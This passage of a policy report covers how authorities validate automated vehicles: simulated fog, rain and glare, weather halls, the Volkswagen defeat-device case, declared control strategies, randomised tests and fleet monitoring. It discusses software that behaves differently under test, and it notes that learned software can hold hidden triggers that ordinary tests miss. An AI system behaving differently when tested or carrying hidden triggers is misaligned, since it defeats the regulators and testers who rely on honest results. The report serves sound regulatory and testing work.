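| Low sun | saturates, with flare in the lens | more background light, shorter range | does not change | the full range of brightness, the lens and the exposure control |

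A simulator can include conditions such as fog and glare and still not test the vehicle's perception. Many simulations give the driving software a finished list of objects, such as a pedestrian 30 m ahead walking at 1.4 m/s. The perception software never runs, so fog makes no difference unless a programmer adds a rule that deletes some pedestrians from the list. The result then reflects what the programmer assumed about fog. A simulator can reveal an unknown reaction to glare only if it produces raw images, lidar points and radar signals and the vehicle's own software processes them.

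Glare is especially hard to simulate. An ordinary image file has 256 levels of brightness per colour, so a sunlit white wall and the sun may both get the highest value. A real camera's exposure control may respond to the sun by darkening the rest of the picture until a pedestrian in the shade disappears. A simulator that supplies finished pictures doesn't reproduce this effect. Simulators also have to lower the friction of a wet road, or a vehicle that detects the pedestrian late will still stop in time in the simulation.

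### Physical models, recordings and learned worlds

A physics-based sensor model uses the droplets, the surfaces and the sensor's design to calculate the signal. The tester can set the visibility to 50 m, repeat exactly the same fog a year later and trace an error to one part of the calculation. But the model contains only the effects that its developers included. If they modelled how fog weakens the lidar's returns but omitted the light that fog scatters back, the simulated lidar data will be too clean. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* explains that simulation is efficient because it models only part of the world, but that this simplification can also cause systematic errors. ASAM therefore considers proving grounds and tests of real vehicles in partly virtual environments essential for checking the models.

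In replay, engineers run the software on recorded sensor data, so conditions such as fog are real. ASAM recommends the technique for reconstructing and analysing dangerous events from a fleet. But a recording cannot respond to the vehicle, so replay can show how far away the software detects a person in fog, but not whether the vehicle would stop. The European Commission calls this open-loop testing, as opposed to closed-loop testing, in which the surroundings react.

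Engineers can also add fog to a recording made on a clear day, but that fog is simulated, and it has to be consistent across sensors. If they add it to the camera images but leave the lidar data unchanged, the software receives clearer lidar data than any vehicle would have in real fog.

Learned world models use a neural network to generate a simulated vehicle's surroundings. On 6 February, Waymo (2026) presented one built on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). Waymo's model produces camera images and lidar data together, and both change with the vehicle's steering and braking. Scenes that engineers reconstruct from recordings break down when the simulated vehicle strays too far from the recorded route, because nobody filmed the views from there. Waymo reports that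 its model remains realistic on a completely new route.

Waymo's engineers change the weather and time of day in the model's scenes with a written prompt. Published examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a flooded suburban street with floating furniture. This makes the model attractive for finding unexpected failures. A generated picture might even have been enough to test the case of the flooded road in San Antonio, since the tester only had to find out whether the car would stop before reaching the water.

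Such a model is much weaker as evidence for an approval. The word "foggy" does not specify visibility in metres, so a tester who wants fog at the limit of the operational design domain (ODD) would have to measure visibility in the generated images. Waymo's announcement does not compare the generated data with real sensor data from the same weather, and it does not mention radar, the sensor that works best in fog. Genie 3 acquired its general knowledge from videos, and Waymo transferred that knowledge to lidar through further training, so lidar data for weather that the fleet has never encountered are an extrapolation. Waymo considers simulations converted from dashcam videos the most realistic because they start from actual footage, but dashcams do not record lidar data.

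### Measuring the difference from reality

To validate a simulator, engineers run the same scenario in the simulator and in reality and compare the results. Riedmaier, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Model Validation and Scenario Selection for Virtual-Based Homologation of Automated Vehicles*, call virtual results about safety meaningless if nobody has examined the model's errors. They demonstrated a complete procedure with a lane-keeping test from an existing UN regulation, using a real car and a simulated copy:

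1. They spread the validation scenarios evenly over the range of speeds and lateral accelerations.
2. They drove and simulated these scenarios, and measured how far the two results differed with a statistical metric.
3. They fitted a regression that predicts the simulator's error anywhere in that range.
4. They took the scenarios for the approval test from recorded driving, simulated them, and allowed for the predicted error when deciding whether the car had crossed the lane marking.

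The last step is the most useful to an authority. If the simulated car stays 10 cm inside its lane and the predicted error is 15 cm, the car has not passed.

Riedmaier and colleagues varied speed and lateral acceleration but not the weather, so their regression cannot predict a simulation's error in fog. They also found that earlier validation work mostly examines single components, such as a sensor model or the vehicle's dynamics, and rarely the behaviour of the whole vehicle. None of the works cited here reports the error of simulated sensors or simulated driving when compared with results in real fog, rain or snow. This is the most serious gap in the case for simulated weather, and an authority should ask a manufacturer for those measurements.

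The comparison should use quantities that matter for driving. The European Commission's examples include the detection rate, the time to collision and the moment when the vehicle starts to brake. Visual realism is a poor substitute, because a neural network may react differently to two pictures that a person can hardly tell apart.

How closely a simulator must match reality is open to dispute. Riedmaier and colleagues describe three standards proposed by Böde and colleagues. Under the weakest, every movement observed in reality must be possible in the simulator and lead to the same decisions. Under the strictest, each movement must also be as likely in the simulator as in reality. A simulator checked only against dry days can meet either standard even if it doesn't simulate fog.

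### How a match on clear days can mislead

Suppose a vehicle's camera can detect a pedestrian up to 80 m away, beyond which the figure is too small in the image, provided at least a fifth of the original contrast remains. Suppose also that the simulator's fog model mistakenly weakens light at only half the real rate. The table compares simulated and real fog for a vehicle that drives at 50 km/h, needs half a second to react and can brake at 4 m/s² on a wet road.

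| | Real vehicle | Simulated vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Detection distance, visibility 10 km | 80 m | 80 m |
| Detection distance, visibility 50 m | 27 m | 54 m |
| Distance needed to stop | 31 m | 31 m |
| Result in the fog | hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h | stops with 23 m to spare |

On a clear day, the mistake changes the contrast at 80 m by about one percentage point, which is too small for any test of detection distance to reveal. The results would agree as well over a thousand clear runs as over ten, and the extra runs would only make the manufacturer more confident.

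Including a few foggy runs may not help if the manufacturer reports an average error. If a simulator has an error of 1 m in each of 95 clear runs and 27 m in each of five foggy runs, its average error is 2.3 m, and it would pass if the permitted average were 3 m. The manufacturer should therefore report the error separately for each condition and, where conditions interact, for each combination.

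### What the credibility rules require

The European Commission's rules on fully automated vehicles have a separate part on the credibility of simulation. A manufacturer must document in a "simulation handbook" what its simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether the programs are correct, what training users need and whether the tool suits the vehicle's ODD. The authority assesses the handbook and may carry out physical tests of the complete tool. The result is a defined range of uses for which the simulation is acceptable.

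Several provisions would catch the faulty fog model if the manufacturer applied them carefully. The validation scenarios have to cover the ODD used in the virtual tests "to the maximum possible extent", so clear-weather validation is not enough for tests in fog. The manufacturer must also identify the inputs that most influence the results, estimate the uncertainty of each and calculate how uncertain the final result is. If the result is uncertain, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin. In the example, a manufacturer that admitted it knew the fog's density only to within a factor of two would have to assume a detection distance of 27 m instead of 54 m, and the vehicle would fail.

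Other provisions leave room for the mistake. The manufacturer may validate the weather, sensor and vehicle models separately or together. If it validates them separately, a fog model that matches what people can see and a lidar model that is accurate in clean air may each pass, even though the combination omits the light scattered back by the droplets. The manufacturer decides how closely the simulation must match reality, though it has to justify the tolerance, and it may reuse results from earlier assessments. The Commission also requires the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the simulation to perform in the same way outside the validated range, which measurements on clear days cannot establish for fog.

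The European Commission's amendment of March 2026 left this part unchanged. Simulation cannot replace the listed physical tests or support an approval alone, but this rule protects against a bad simulator only in the conditions those tests include. No listed test specifies fog, so the evidence about fog may in practice come entirely from simulation.

The new UN rules require manufacturers to demonstrate the credibility of track and real-road tests as well as simulations, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This is sensible because artificial fog in a test hall, like simulated fog, only approximates real fog. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft global regulation, adds that a simulation's limitations must be understood and that authorities may require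 demonstrations, audits or further tests.

The European Commission also expects virtual confirmatory tests to stay within the scope and capability of the simulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the Commission's proposed explanation of draft Regulation No. 185. An authority therefore couldn't sensibly use a simulator validated only for clear weather to check a claim about fog.

None of these accounts mentions a numerical limit for the error in rain or fog. The guidance for both UN texts may give more detail, since GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* includes frameworks for the credibility of simulation. The rules on simulation will affect more than automated driving. The United Kingdom and the European Commission have proposed virtual tests as an optional alternative to physical ones in other UN regulations, using Regulation No.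 185 as the basis. A workshop on the subject left some issues open (GlobalAutoRegs).

In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) also hold that test results have value as evidence in a safety case only if somebody has validated the tools behind them. These tools include the models of sensors and conditions, as well as the dummies and measuring equipment on a test track. They do not explain how to validate them.

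### Artificial rain, fog and sun

Weather halls can supply some of the missing measurements. The EU rules allow physical tests at any facility that replicates the conditions of the ODD. Cerema, a French public research centre, has operated a chamber in Clermont-Ferrand that is roughly 30 m long and produces fog with visibility from about 10 m upwards and rain of about 20 to 180 mm per hour. The hall of JARI, the Japan Automobile Research Institute, is about 200 m long and produces fog with visibility of up to about 80 m, rain of 30, 50 or 80 mm per hour, and glare from a strong lamp. These approximate figures date from around 2020, and the equipment at either site may have changed since.

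The length of a test hall or chamber limits how fast a car can be driven in it. A car that accelerates at 3 m/s² and brakes on a wet floor at 4 m/s² needs about 56 m to reach 50 km/h and stop again, which leaves more than 140 m of a 200 m hall for the approach. Reaching 100 km/h and stopping would take 225 m, more than the length of the hall. In a chamber 30 m long, even a test at 30 km/h would leave only about 10 m between accelerating and braking, so the chamber is better suited to sensors that stand still or move slowly.

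The rain in both halls is also too heavy for some approval tests. On the figures above, neither hall could reproduce the limit of 10 mm per hour in the earlier example of an ODD. Their cloudbursts would show whether the vehicle recognises that it has left its ODD.

Artificial rain can differ from natural rain even at the same number of millimetres per hour. A large natural raindrop, 3 mm across, hits the ground at about 8 m/s, but the same drop falling only 2 m from rest reaches about 5.4 m/s. A rain gauge measures how much water arrives per hour, which is the amount in the air multiplied by its speed. To give the same reading, the slower rain must have about one and a half times as much water in the air, so a lidar beam would meet more drops. Nozzles can also produce different drop sizes and wet the floor unevenly. An operator should therefore measure drop size and speed as well as rainfall.

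Fog poses a similar problem. Two fogs in which a person can see equally far can weaken a lidar beam by different amounts if their droplets differ in size, particularly if many droplets are about as small as the laser's wavelength.

A lamp imitates the sun poorly for a moving car because its angle above the horizon increases as the car approaches, whereas the sun is so far away that its angle stays the same. A lamp 3.5 m above the camera appears 2 degrees high from 100 m away and 8 degrees high from 25 m. If a camera fails only when the sun is between 4 and 8 degrees above the horizon, the lamp would be at those angles only during the last part of the drive, perhaps after the camera had already detected the pedestrian.

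### Which conditions to test where

Simulation is reliable where the effect of the weather is simple and engineers have measured it. Once they know the friction of a wet surface, they can calculate braking distances for thousands of situations. They can also simulate the effect of bad weather on the sensors without modelling glare or standing water. For example, a tester can switch off the camera and the radar, separately and together, and observe what the vehicle does. This would expose the faulty program that reports an empty road when it ignores both sensors, but it would not show whether real glare disables the camera.

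For low sun on a wet road, an outdoor track is better than a simulator or an indoor hall. The tester needs a clear evening, a straight that points towards the sunset, and a water tanker, but doesn't have to wait for autumn or rain. At the latitude of Frankfurt, the sun takes about half an hour to sink from 8 to 4 degrees above the horizon. If each run takes five minutes, the laboratory can complete six wet runs in that time, with dry runs the evening before for comparison.

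| Condition | Best use of simulation | Best physical test |
|---|---|---|
| Wet road, braking only | most tests, after friction measurements | a few checks on a wetted track |
| Darkness and clothing | search for suspicious combinations | track at night |
| Low sun on a wet road | search for suspicious angles | wetted outdoor track in the evening |
| Rain on the sensors | variations, after validation | sprinklers on a track, then natural rain |
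| Steady fog at low speed | variations, after validation | hall |
| Fog banks at motorway speed | search only | road in the foggy season |
| Spray behind lorries | search only | long wetted track, then motorway in rain |
| Snow, slush and road salt | search only | winter track and winter roads |

Snow and dirt depend most on the season, because they build up on the sensors over hours of driving. A radar cover that is clean at the start of a journey may be crusted with slush and salt an hour later, which reduces the radar's range. A short track test with a clean car will miss this effect, and so will a simulator that resets the sensors before each scenario. If a manufacturer applies for approval in July without data from a previous winter, the authority has good reason to insist that the ODD exclude snow until the vehicle has driven through a winter.

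## How did emissions rules deal with vehicles that behaved differently outside the test?

Approval authorities have already had to deal with diesel cars that passed their emissions tests but on the road emitted more nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of gases that irritate the lungs. This is the best-documented case of approved vehicles behaving differently under different conditions, and some of the remedies could be adapted to automated driving.

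### Three diesels on five routes

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes West Virginia University's tests of three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. The researchers put a portable gas analyser in each car and drove five routes in California: a motorway into Los Angeles, a mountain road towards Mount Baldy, and the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. Two of the cars also went through the official test cycle on rollers in a laboratory run by the state's air regulator. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified these two as Volkswagens.

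The US limit for NOx was about 0.043 g/km.

| | Car A (Volkswagen) | Car B (Volkswagen) | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official cycle in the laboratory | 0.022 g/km | 0.016 g/km | not tested there |
| Four routes in cities and on the motorway | well above the limit | well above the limit | at or below the limit |
| All five routes | 15 to 35 times the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit | about 10 times the limit, on the mountain road only |

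Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. The comparison is inexact because the roads had hills and traffic that the laboratory rollers did not reproduce. But the engines were already warm on the road, which should have lowered emissions compared with the official cycle, which starts cold. Car C also showed that a diesel could meet the limit in ordinary city and motorway traffic.

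Thompson and colleagues drove Car B almost 4,000 km further, between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. A tester who used only such a stretch would have concluded that the car met the limit.

The measurements did not show the cause, and Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars. In September 2015, sixteen months after their report, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that Volkswagen's software made the emission controls work differently during official tests.

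Other manufacturers' cars also had high emissions on the road. ICCT (2014) combined the American results with data from Europe, covering 15 diesel cars, 97 trips and more than 140 hours of driving. On average, the cars emitted about seven times the European NOx limit.

The tests in California also found a harmless kind of context dependence. Car B's particle filter burned off its soot about every 756 km, and the number of particles in the exhaust then rose by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The official American cycle is about 18 km long, so a test started at a random moment would have roughly a 2 per cent chance of including the start of this cleaning. EU procedures measure emissions during cleaning separately and weight the result by how often cleaning happens. This works because regulators know that the filter has to clean itself, so they can deliberately look for the cleaning.

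### When does adaptation become a defeat device?

Regulation (EC) No 715/2007, the EU's emissions law for cars, bans defeat devices. A defeat device is a design element that senses temperature, speed or any other parameter to change how the emission controls work, and that makes them less effective in conditions reasonably expected in normal use. An authority therefore does not have to prove that the car recognises a test, and a control that weakens in all cold weather can be a defeat device.

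The law has exceptions, mainly for devices needed to protect the engine against damage or accident and to keep the vehicle safe. ICCT (2015) distinguished Volkswagen's illegal device from loopholes, which manufacturers exploit by following the letter of a rule but ignoring its intent. Much of the dispute was about how far the exception for engine protection extends.

In three rulings of July 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered Volkswagen cars with new software, which the company had installed to replace the version with the illegal device. In these cars, exhaust gas recirculation, which reduces NOx, worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C and at altitudes below 1,000 m. The official laboratory test took place at 20 to 30 °C, so recirculation was fully active during the test, but the average annual temperature in Germany is only about 10 °C.

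The Court judged "normal use" by actual driving conditions in the EU, not laboratory conditions, and so found that the temperature range was a defeat device. Volkswagen argued that recirculation outside the range would clog engine parts, but the Court held that gradual clogging did not justify the device. The exception to the ban covers only an immediate risk of damage serious enough to endanger people while the car is moving, and only if no other technical solution was available at the time of approval. Even then, a device that has to operate for most of the year under normal conditions is illegal, because otherwise the exception would apply more often than the rule.

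Germany's approval authority had examined and accepted the new software. So an authority can know about a strategy and still misjudge whether it is legitimate.

A driverless taxi could raise a similar question. Suppose its computer processes fewer camera images per second above 30 °C to avoid overheating, so the taxi detects pedestrians later. The manufacturer has a sound engineering reason for this, and the taxi does not react to being tested. But if the approval tests take place in cooler spring weather, the taxi will perform better in them than it does on hot July days.

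The Court's rulings apply only to emissions, but its reasoning would help an assessor here. The assessor could ask whether such heat is normal within the operational design domain (ODD), whether better cooling would solve the problem, and how many hours a year the restriction applies. In Seville, it might apply on most summer afternoons. The manufacturer would then have to show that the taxi slows enough to compensate, and the authority should test the taxi with the restriction active.

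### Road tests, declared strategies and checks after sale

Before the scandal, a European Commission working group was already preparing on-road emissions tests for type approval. Its members included most of the organisations that supplied European data for the ICCT's 2014 comparison. Since September 2017, new types of car in the EU have had to pass a test on public roads with a portable analyser as well as the laboratory test.

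Traffic, gradients and weather differ from one trip to the next, so a manufacturer can't tune the car to a single known sequence of speeds. A trip at 5 °C would also reveal an emissions control that works fully only above 15 °C. Diesel cars approved under these rules generally emit much less NOx on the road than those sold just before the rules took effect.

The road test still has limits that manufacturers know in advance. The first version covered temperatures from slightly below freezing to 35 °C and altitudes up to 1,300 m. It allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 mg/km. In the coldest, hottest and highest parts of these ranges, it also divided the measured emissions by 1.6, so a car could emit about 269 mg/km just below freezing and pass. The EU later reduced the factor of 2.1, but a trip outside the permitted conditions still does not count.

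The second remedy was a duty to declare. Since 2016, manufacturers have had to describe to EU authorities their auxiliary emission strategies, which replace or modify the basic strategy under specific ambient or operating conditions. The United States already had a similar duty. In January 2017, the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose at least eight software functions in diesel models of the Jeep Grand Cherokee and Ram 1500. The duty allowed the agency to act while it was still investigating whether the functions were defeat devices. Fiat Chrysler settled the American civil claims in 2019.

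The third remedy, independent checks of vehicles already on sale, also covered these models. In *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, Besch, Chalagalla and Carder tested five of them, from model years 2014 and 2015, on rollers and in traffic. Using both settings lets testers check whether a car passes the official cycle but emits more outside it.

Such checks can be cheap. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report that their university received about $69,000 for the study that exposed Volkswagen, after proposing a budget of about $194,000 with several options. In the EU, the 2018 reform of type approval required member states to check cars on the market. It also let the European Commission test vehicles itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules.

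Testers may still have missed some devices. Five years after the scandal, ICCT (2020) listed undetected defeat devices and the effect of ambient conditions on emissions among the unknowns about American vehicles.

### One number and an open-ended task

NOx is a single quantity with a legal limit. The Volkswagens exceeded that limit during most of their driving, so a few trips were enough to detect it. Thompson and colleagues could compare emissions on a city street with those in a roller test because both were measured in grams per kilometre.

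Automated driving has no figure equivalent to the one used for emissions. If a vehicle brakes harder on one trip than on another, traffic may be the reason. Testing outside the laboratory, which worked well for emissions, is therefore not enough on its own, and testers also need paired tests.

More NOx is always worse, but slowing down in rain can be necessary for safety, so an authority can't simply ban every feature that changes an automated vehicle's performance with the weather.

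Emissions testers used their own analyser, which worked independently of the car's computer. Testers of automated vehicles should likewise measure positions, speeds and light with their own instruments instead of relying on the vehicle's log.

### Duties to declare in the rules on automated driving

The control strategies in the European Commission's 2022 regulation closely resemble auxiliary emission strategies, because both respond to specific ambient or operating conditions. UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping uses the same idea, and both regulations require manufacturers to explain their control strategies.

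The Commission gave this duty some force by requiring test results to match the manufacturer's description, including the control strategies. Suppose the manufacturer has declared that the vehicle approaches crossings at 30 km/h instead of 40 km/h in the wet. If a paired test shows the lower speed, the result matches. If the vehicle also brakes later at dusk and the description doesn't mention it, the authority can object before anyone has determined how dangerous the late braking is. The disclosure rule gave the EPA much the same advantage.

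Manufacturers must also declare automated driving functions that are installed but switched off, and document how data are processed if the system continues to learn. They keep some confidential safety analyses but must open them for inspection. Each software version relevant to the approval has an identifier, so an authority can check whether vehicles on the road run the version it tested.

These declarations are easiest to use when engineers wrote the behaviour as explicit rules. A neural network contains no list of strategies for its manufacturer to declare. The manufacturer could truthfully state that the camera image affects braking, and the assessor would still not know that reflective strips prevent it. Researchers have also shown that learned software can contain hidden triggers that change its behaviour and that ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal.

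The 2022 regulation does not expressly ban behaviour specific to tests. Its closest provision covers changes to the system that are necessary for testing, such as altered map data. These changes must not affect the results, and the test report should document them. The provision does not cover software that every car of the type carries.

The EU's 2018 framework law fills part of this gap. It forbids manufacturers to use design strategies that alter a vehicle's performance in tests if the vehicle then fails to comply under conditions expected in normal operation. The ban applies to all type-approved vehicles, including automated ones. But to enforce it, an authority has to identify a requirement that the vehicle breaks on the road. It can point to a limit for NOx, but for automated driving it may have to prove that a particular late reaction was an "unreasonable risk", which is much harder.

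### Tests that the manufacturer cannot predict

Unpredictable tests protect against both deliberate evasion and innocent tuning to a known test. Suppose a vehicle passes every test on a published list but fails in 5 per cent of all other combinations of traffic and conditions. If the authority draws 20 of those other combinations at random after the manufacturer has finalised the software, the vehicle has a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of passing them all. With 60 combinations, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. These figures assume that the vehicle fails whenever one of its failing combinations is tested.

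The randomly drawn test conditions have to cover the whole operational design domain (ODD), including the weather. Random trips made only above 15 °C, for example, would not have revealed the lower end of the temperature range in the diesel cars.

EU authorities already have much of the power they need to make tests unpredictable, because they define the combinations of test parameters. They must record their choices so that others can repeat the tests. Keeping the combinations secret is therefore useful only before the test, and the authority should draw new ones for the next vehicle. For automated valet parking, however, the European Commission lets the manufacturer select the relevant scenarios from the list. The authority sets the pass criteria and can require additional scenarios, so how unpredictable the tests are depends on whether it adds any.

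According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the European Commission's proposed explanation, the assessor may also draw on the system description and the safety concept in confirmatory testing under UN Regulation No. 185. The manufacturer writes both of these documents and the safety case, so it could guess many of the tests unless the assessor adds combinations of conditions that none of the three mentions.

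Independent researchers would find it harder to repeat the Californian discovery with a driverless taxi. They can test a privately owned diesel car without the manufacturer's help, but they can at most ride as passengers in a taxi that only its operator owns, so they cannot take it to a track, fit their own instruments and run paired tests. Authorities would have to obtain vehicles from such fleets for independent testing themselves, or make access to them a condition of approval.

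## What can monitoring after approval find?

Outsiders can rarely test a driverless taxi, but its manufacturer can collect data from every hour its fleet drives. A large fleet soon drives into conditions that no test programme covered. Whether anyone learns from them depends on what the vehicle records and how quickly the manufacturer responds.

### One encounter a day

A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, drives 10,000 hours a day in total. If low sun over standing water occurs in one hour in 10,000, the fleet encounters it about once a day. In three days, the fleet covers the 30,000 hours that a random test programme would need for a 95 per cent chance of encountering this condition.

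On the earlier assumptions, the vehicle brakes noticeably late in half of these encounters and kills somebody in one out of 100. The fleet would then cause a death about every 100 days, with roughly 50 cases of late braking on average before the first death. A manufacturer that collects and analyses those cases has a fair chance of finding the fault before anyone dies, while one that investigates only collisions may not start looking until after a death.

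Encounters average one a day, but they come in clusters with long gaps between them. Vehicles in one city share the same weather, so if the sun comes out after a shower, many of them meet glare and standing water within the same hour. Suppose all 365 encounters in a year fall on ten autumn evenings. A fleet that starts operating in March will drive for months without an encounter and then have about 36 in one evening. The chance of at least one death on that first evening is 31 per cent, and no manufacturer can write and test a software update between the first encounter and the last. The manufacturer can only withdraw the vehicles from the affected streets, which requires somebody to be watching the data that evening.

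What monitoring finds also depends on where the vehicles drive. One street that runs west and drains badly may produce most of a city's encounters with the relevant conditions, so a taxi that never goes there adds little evidence. A fleet in Seville could drive millions of hours and reveal little about how the same vehicles would behave in Hamburg in November.

### Near misses that the vehicle does not notice

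Hard braking is easy to log because the vehicle measures its own deceleration. Late braking is harder to log because the software needs an estimate of when braking should have started. If glare completely hides a pedestrian from the vehicle and the pedestrian jumps back, the log will show nothing unusual.

Analysing a recording afterwards can show that a vehicle detected a pedestrian late or not at all. If the pedestrian becomes recognisable in the camera images only at 10 m, a program that doesn't have to run in real time can trace the figure back through earlier images and calculate when the vehicle should have detected it. Reports from passengers, other road users and the police can also help. The European Commission allows for such evidence by defining in-service monitoring to include data from other sources as well as from the manufacturer.

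The record must also include the conditions, so that engineers can see what separate cases of late braking have in common. The time, position and direction of travel give the sun's angle. Wetness is harder to establish, but wiper activity, a nearby weather station and a short clip of the original video can help. Engineers also need the software version and the system's own estimate of the weather, which may differ from the actual weather.

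### What manufacturers have to report

The European Commission's 2022 regulation sets three deadlines for reports.

| What the manufacturer reports | Deadline | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions involving the active ADS that lead to an injury needing medical assistance, an airbag deployment or damage above a threshold | without delay | approval authorities, market surveillance authorities and the Commission |
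| Certain occurrences that the manufacturer has to remedy, such as driving outside the operational design domain (ODD) or failing to reach a safe stop | one month | the same |
| All listed occurrences, including misuse, repairs, tampering and cybersecurity problems | every year | the authority that granted the approval, which shares the report with the others |

The Commission does not give a figure for the damage threshold. In the annual report, the manufacturer must show that the vehicle's performance is consistent with the assessment before approval and that it has dealt with any significant new safety problem.

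Near misses fall under "non-critical occurrences", which include emergency manoeuvres to prevent a collision, but near misses have no separate entry in the list of reportable occurrences. A manufacturer could report one under driving performance, where the list is open-ended, or as a newly identified safety-relevant scenario. If it does neither, the authority may not learn of the problem until there is a collision.

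The reporting rules also do not require the manufacturer to state the weather, light or road conditions. The Commission expects the annual figures as totals per hour or per kilometre, which can almost completely hide a dangerous condition. Suppose the vehicles in the example make an emergency manoeuvre once in 1,000 hours of ordinary driving but once in every five hours of low sun over standing water. Over a year, ordinary driving produces about 3,650 manoeuvres and the dangerous condition only 73. These add 2 per cent to the total, hardly more than it might vary by chance. Sorting the same data by condition would show 73 manoeuvres in 365 hours of low sun over standing water, where the ordinary rate would have produced fewer than one.

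Authorities may request the supporting data, and the manufacturer should tell the granting authority if it has processed the data beforehand. The power to request data is useful, but an authority that sees an increase of 2 per cent has little reason to use it. A simple improvement would be to require totals for each combination of weather, light and road surface, and the hours driven in each.

In the United States, NHTSA requires manufacturers and operators to report certain safety incidents on public roads, including those involving prototypes and driver assistance. The crash data it has published from these reports include columns for weather, lighting and road surface, so collecting this information is practical. But the columns are too coarse to identify glare, because "daylight" covers both a high sun behind the car and a low sun ahead of it.

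### Reporting under the UN rules

The draft global regulation of January 2026 required manufacturers to report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving. It also required an on-board system that records safety-relevant data. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, explain that the data serve both to monitor safety performance and to investigate incidents. These two uses need different records, because an investigator can look up the weather for one crash, but somebody searching for a pattern in thousands of near misses needs the weather recorded in every entry.

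Much of the detail will be in the guidance for the global regulation and Regulation No. 185. GlobalAutoRegs reports that this guidance is due to include reporting templates and definitions of thresholds. How useful the reports are for finding triggering conditions will depend largely on whether the templates include fields for details such as the sun's angle or the wetness of the road.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal that reportable failures should include systematic or repeated deviations from driving performance requirements. Late braking in low sun over standing water would count as systematic, but the manufacturer would notice the repetition only after sorting the cases by condition. The proposal would require only a single report for some failures that reveal an unreasonable risk.

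Under another proposal, from May 2026, manufacturers would analyse every occurrence but would not always have to identify a corrective action, and they could close a case without carrying out every action they had identified (GlobalAutoRegs). This is reasonable for a fleet with thousands of minor events a year, but an analyst could close each encounter with the rare condition as an isolated oddity. Searches for cases similar to a new one should therefore include closed cases.

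### Has the vehicle left its operating conditions?

A vehicle can also react to a dangerous condition before anyone analyses reports. An ODD monitor estimates current conditions and compares them with the ODD's limits. It might use a rain sensor, a thermometer, a map and a camera-based estimate of visibility. If any condition is outside those limits, the vehicle slows down or stops safely.

A monitor's estimates of driving conditions contain errors, so it will sometimes miss an exit from the operational design domain (ODD) and sometimes report one that has not happened. Suppose the ODD allows rain of up to 10 mm per hour and the monitor's rainfall estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 mm. In rain of 12 mm, the monitor has a 16 per cent chance of reading less than 10 mm and letting the vehicle continue. In permitted rain of 8 mm, it has the same chance of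 stopping the vehicle needlessly. If the manufacturer lowers the alarm level to 8 mm, the chance of a miss at 12 mm falls to about 2 per cent, but the chance of a needless stop at 8 mm rises to 50 per cent.

Taking several readings helps only if their errors are independent. A dirty rain sensor may give the same wrong value all day.

### Is the sensor input unfamiliar?

Other detectors do not need a list of limits. They compare the present sensor data with the data on which developers trained the driving software. A typical detector works like this:

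1. The developers pass many familiar images through a neural network, which converts each into a point, so that similar images lie close together.
2. They choose a distance from these points beyond which an image counts as unfamiliar, usually so that only a small share of familiar images exceeds it.
3. On the road, the detector converts each new image in the same way and raises an alarm if the point lies too far from the familiar ones.

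A false-alarm rate that looks low in a laboratory can be too high for use in a vehicle. At ten images per second, a rate of 1 per cent produces 360 false alarms an hour. Developers can reduce this number by requiring several unfamiliar images in a row before the system raises an alarm, but this delays the alarm.

Even a rate of 1 per cent per hour of driving causes problems for a fleet. The table shows three illustrative settings for a detector in the 1,000 vehicles. It assumes that the vehicles drive a total of 10,000 hours each day and that the dangerous condition occurs in one of those hours.

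| Setting | Share of dangerous hours detected | Share of other hours with a false alarm | Correct alarms per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99% | 10% | 0.99 | 1,000 |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 0.9 | 100 |
| Strict | 50% | 0.01% | 0.5 | 1 |

On the medium setting, fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. If every alarm stopped the vehicle, it would cause a hundred needless stops a day, some in dangerous places. But the same setting is suitable for deciding which recordings to keep, because a few analysts can review a hundred a day. A manufacturer can therefore use a strict threshold to control the vehicle and a more sensitive one to collect data.

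NHTSA's March 2026 findings on Tesla are evidence of missed detections on the road, but they give no miss rate, because the agency started from crashes and did not count the times the software worked. An authority that wants to rely on a detector should ask for its miss rate and false-alarm rate under each condition, measured over whole drives as well as on single images. Detectors do much better when unfamiliar images are very different from the training data, so a good average may come mostly from easy cases.

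### How a fault can pass both checks

The faulty program described earlier would trigger neither kind of alarm. Low sun and standing water are both within the ODD, so the ODD monitor correctly reports that the vehicle may continue. The training data probably include thousands of images with glare and thousands with wet roads, so the detector may find nothing unusual either. The fault is in the rules for combining the two sensors, which the detector does not examine.

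Monitoring can miss other faults in the same way. At night, the detector may register reflective strips on a pedestrian's clothing as similar to the reflective signs it was trained on. A better detector would not have helped in the San Antonio flood, because the taxi had recognised the water.

Checking whether the system's decisions are consistent can find some of these faults. For example, a monitor could raise an alarm whenever the software ignores the camera and the radar at the same time, or when it was tracking a pedestrian at 60 m but loses them at 40 m without anything having passed in front. The second check is especially useful because nobody has to know in advance whether glare, fog or clothing will cause the failure. But it can't find failures in which the system never detected the pedestrian.

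### From a near miss to a new test

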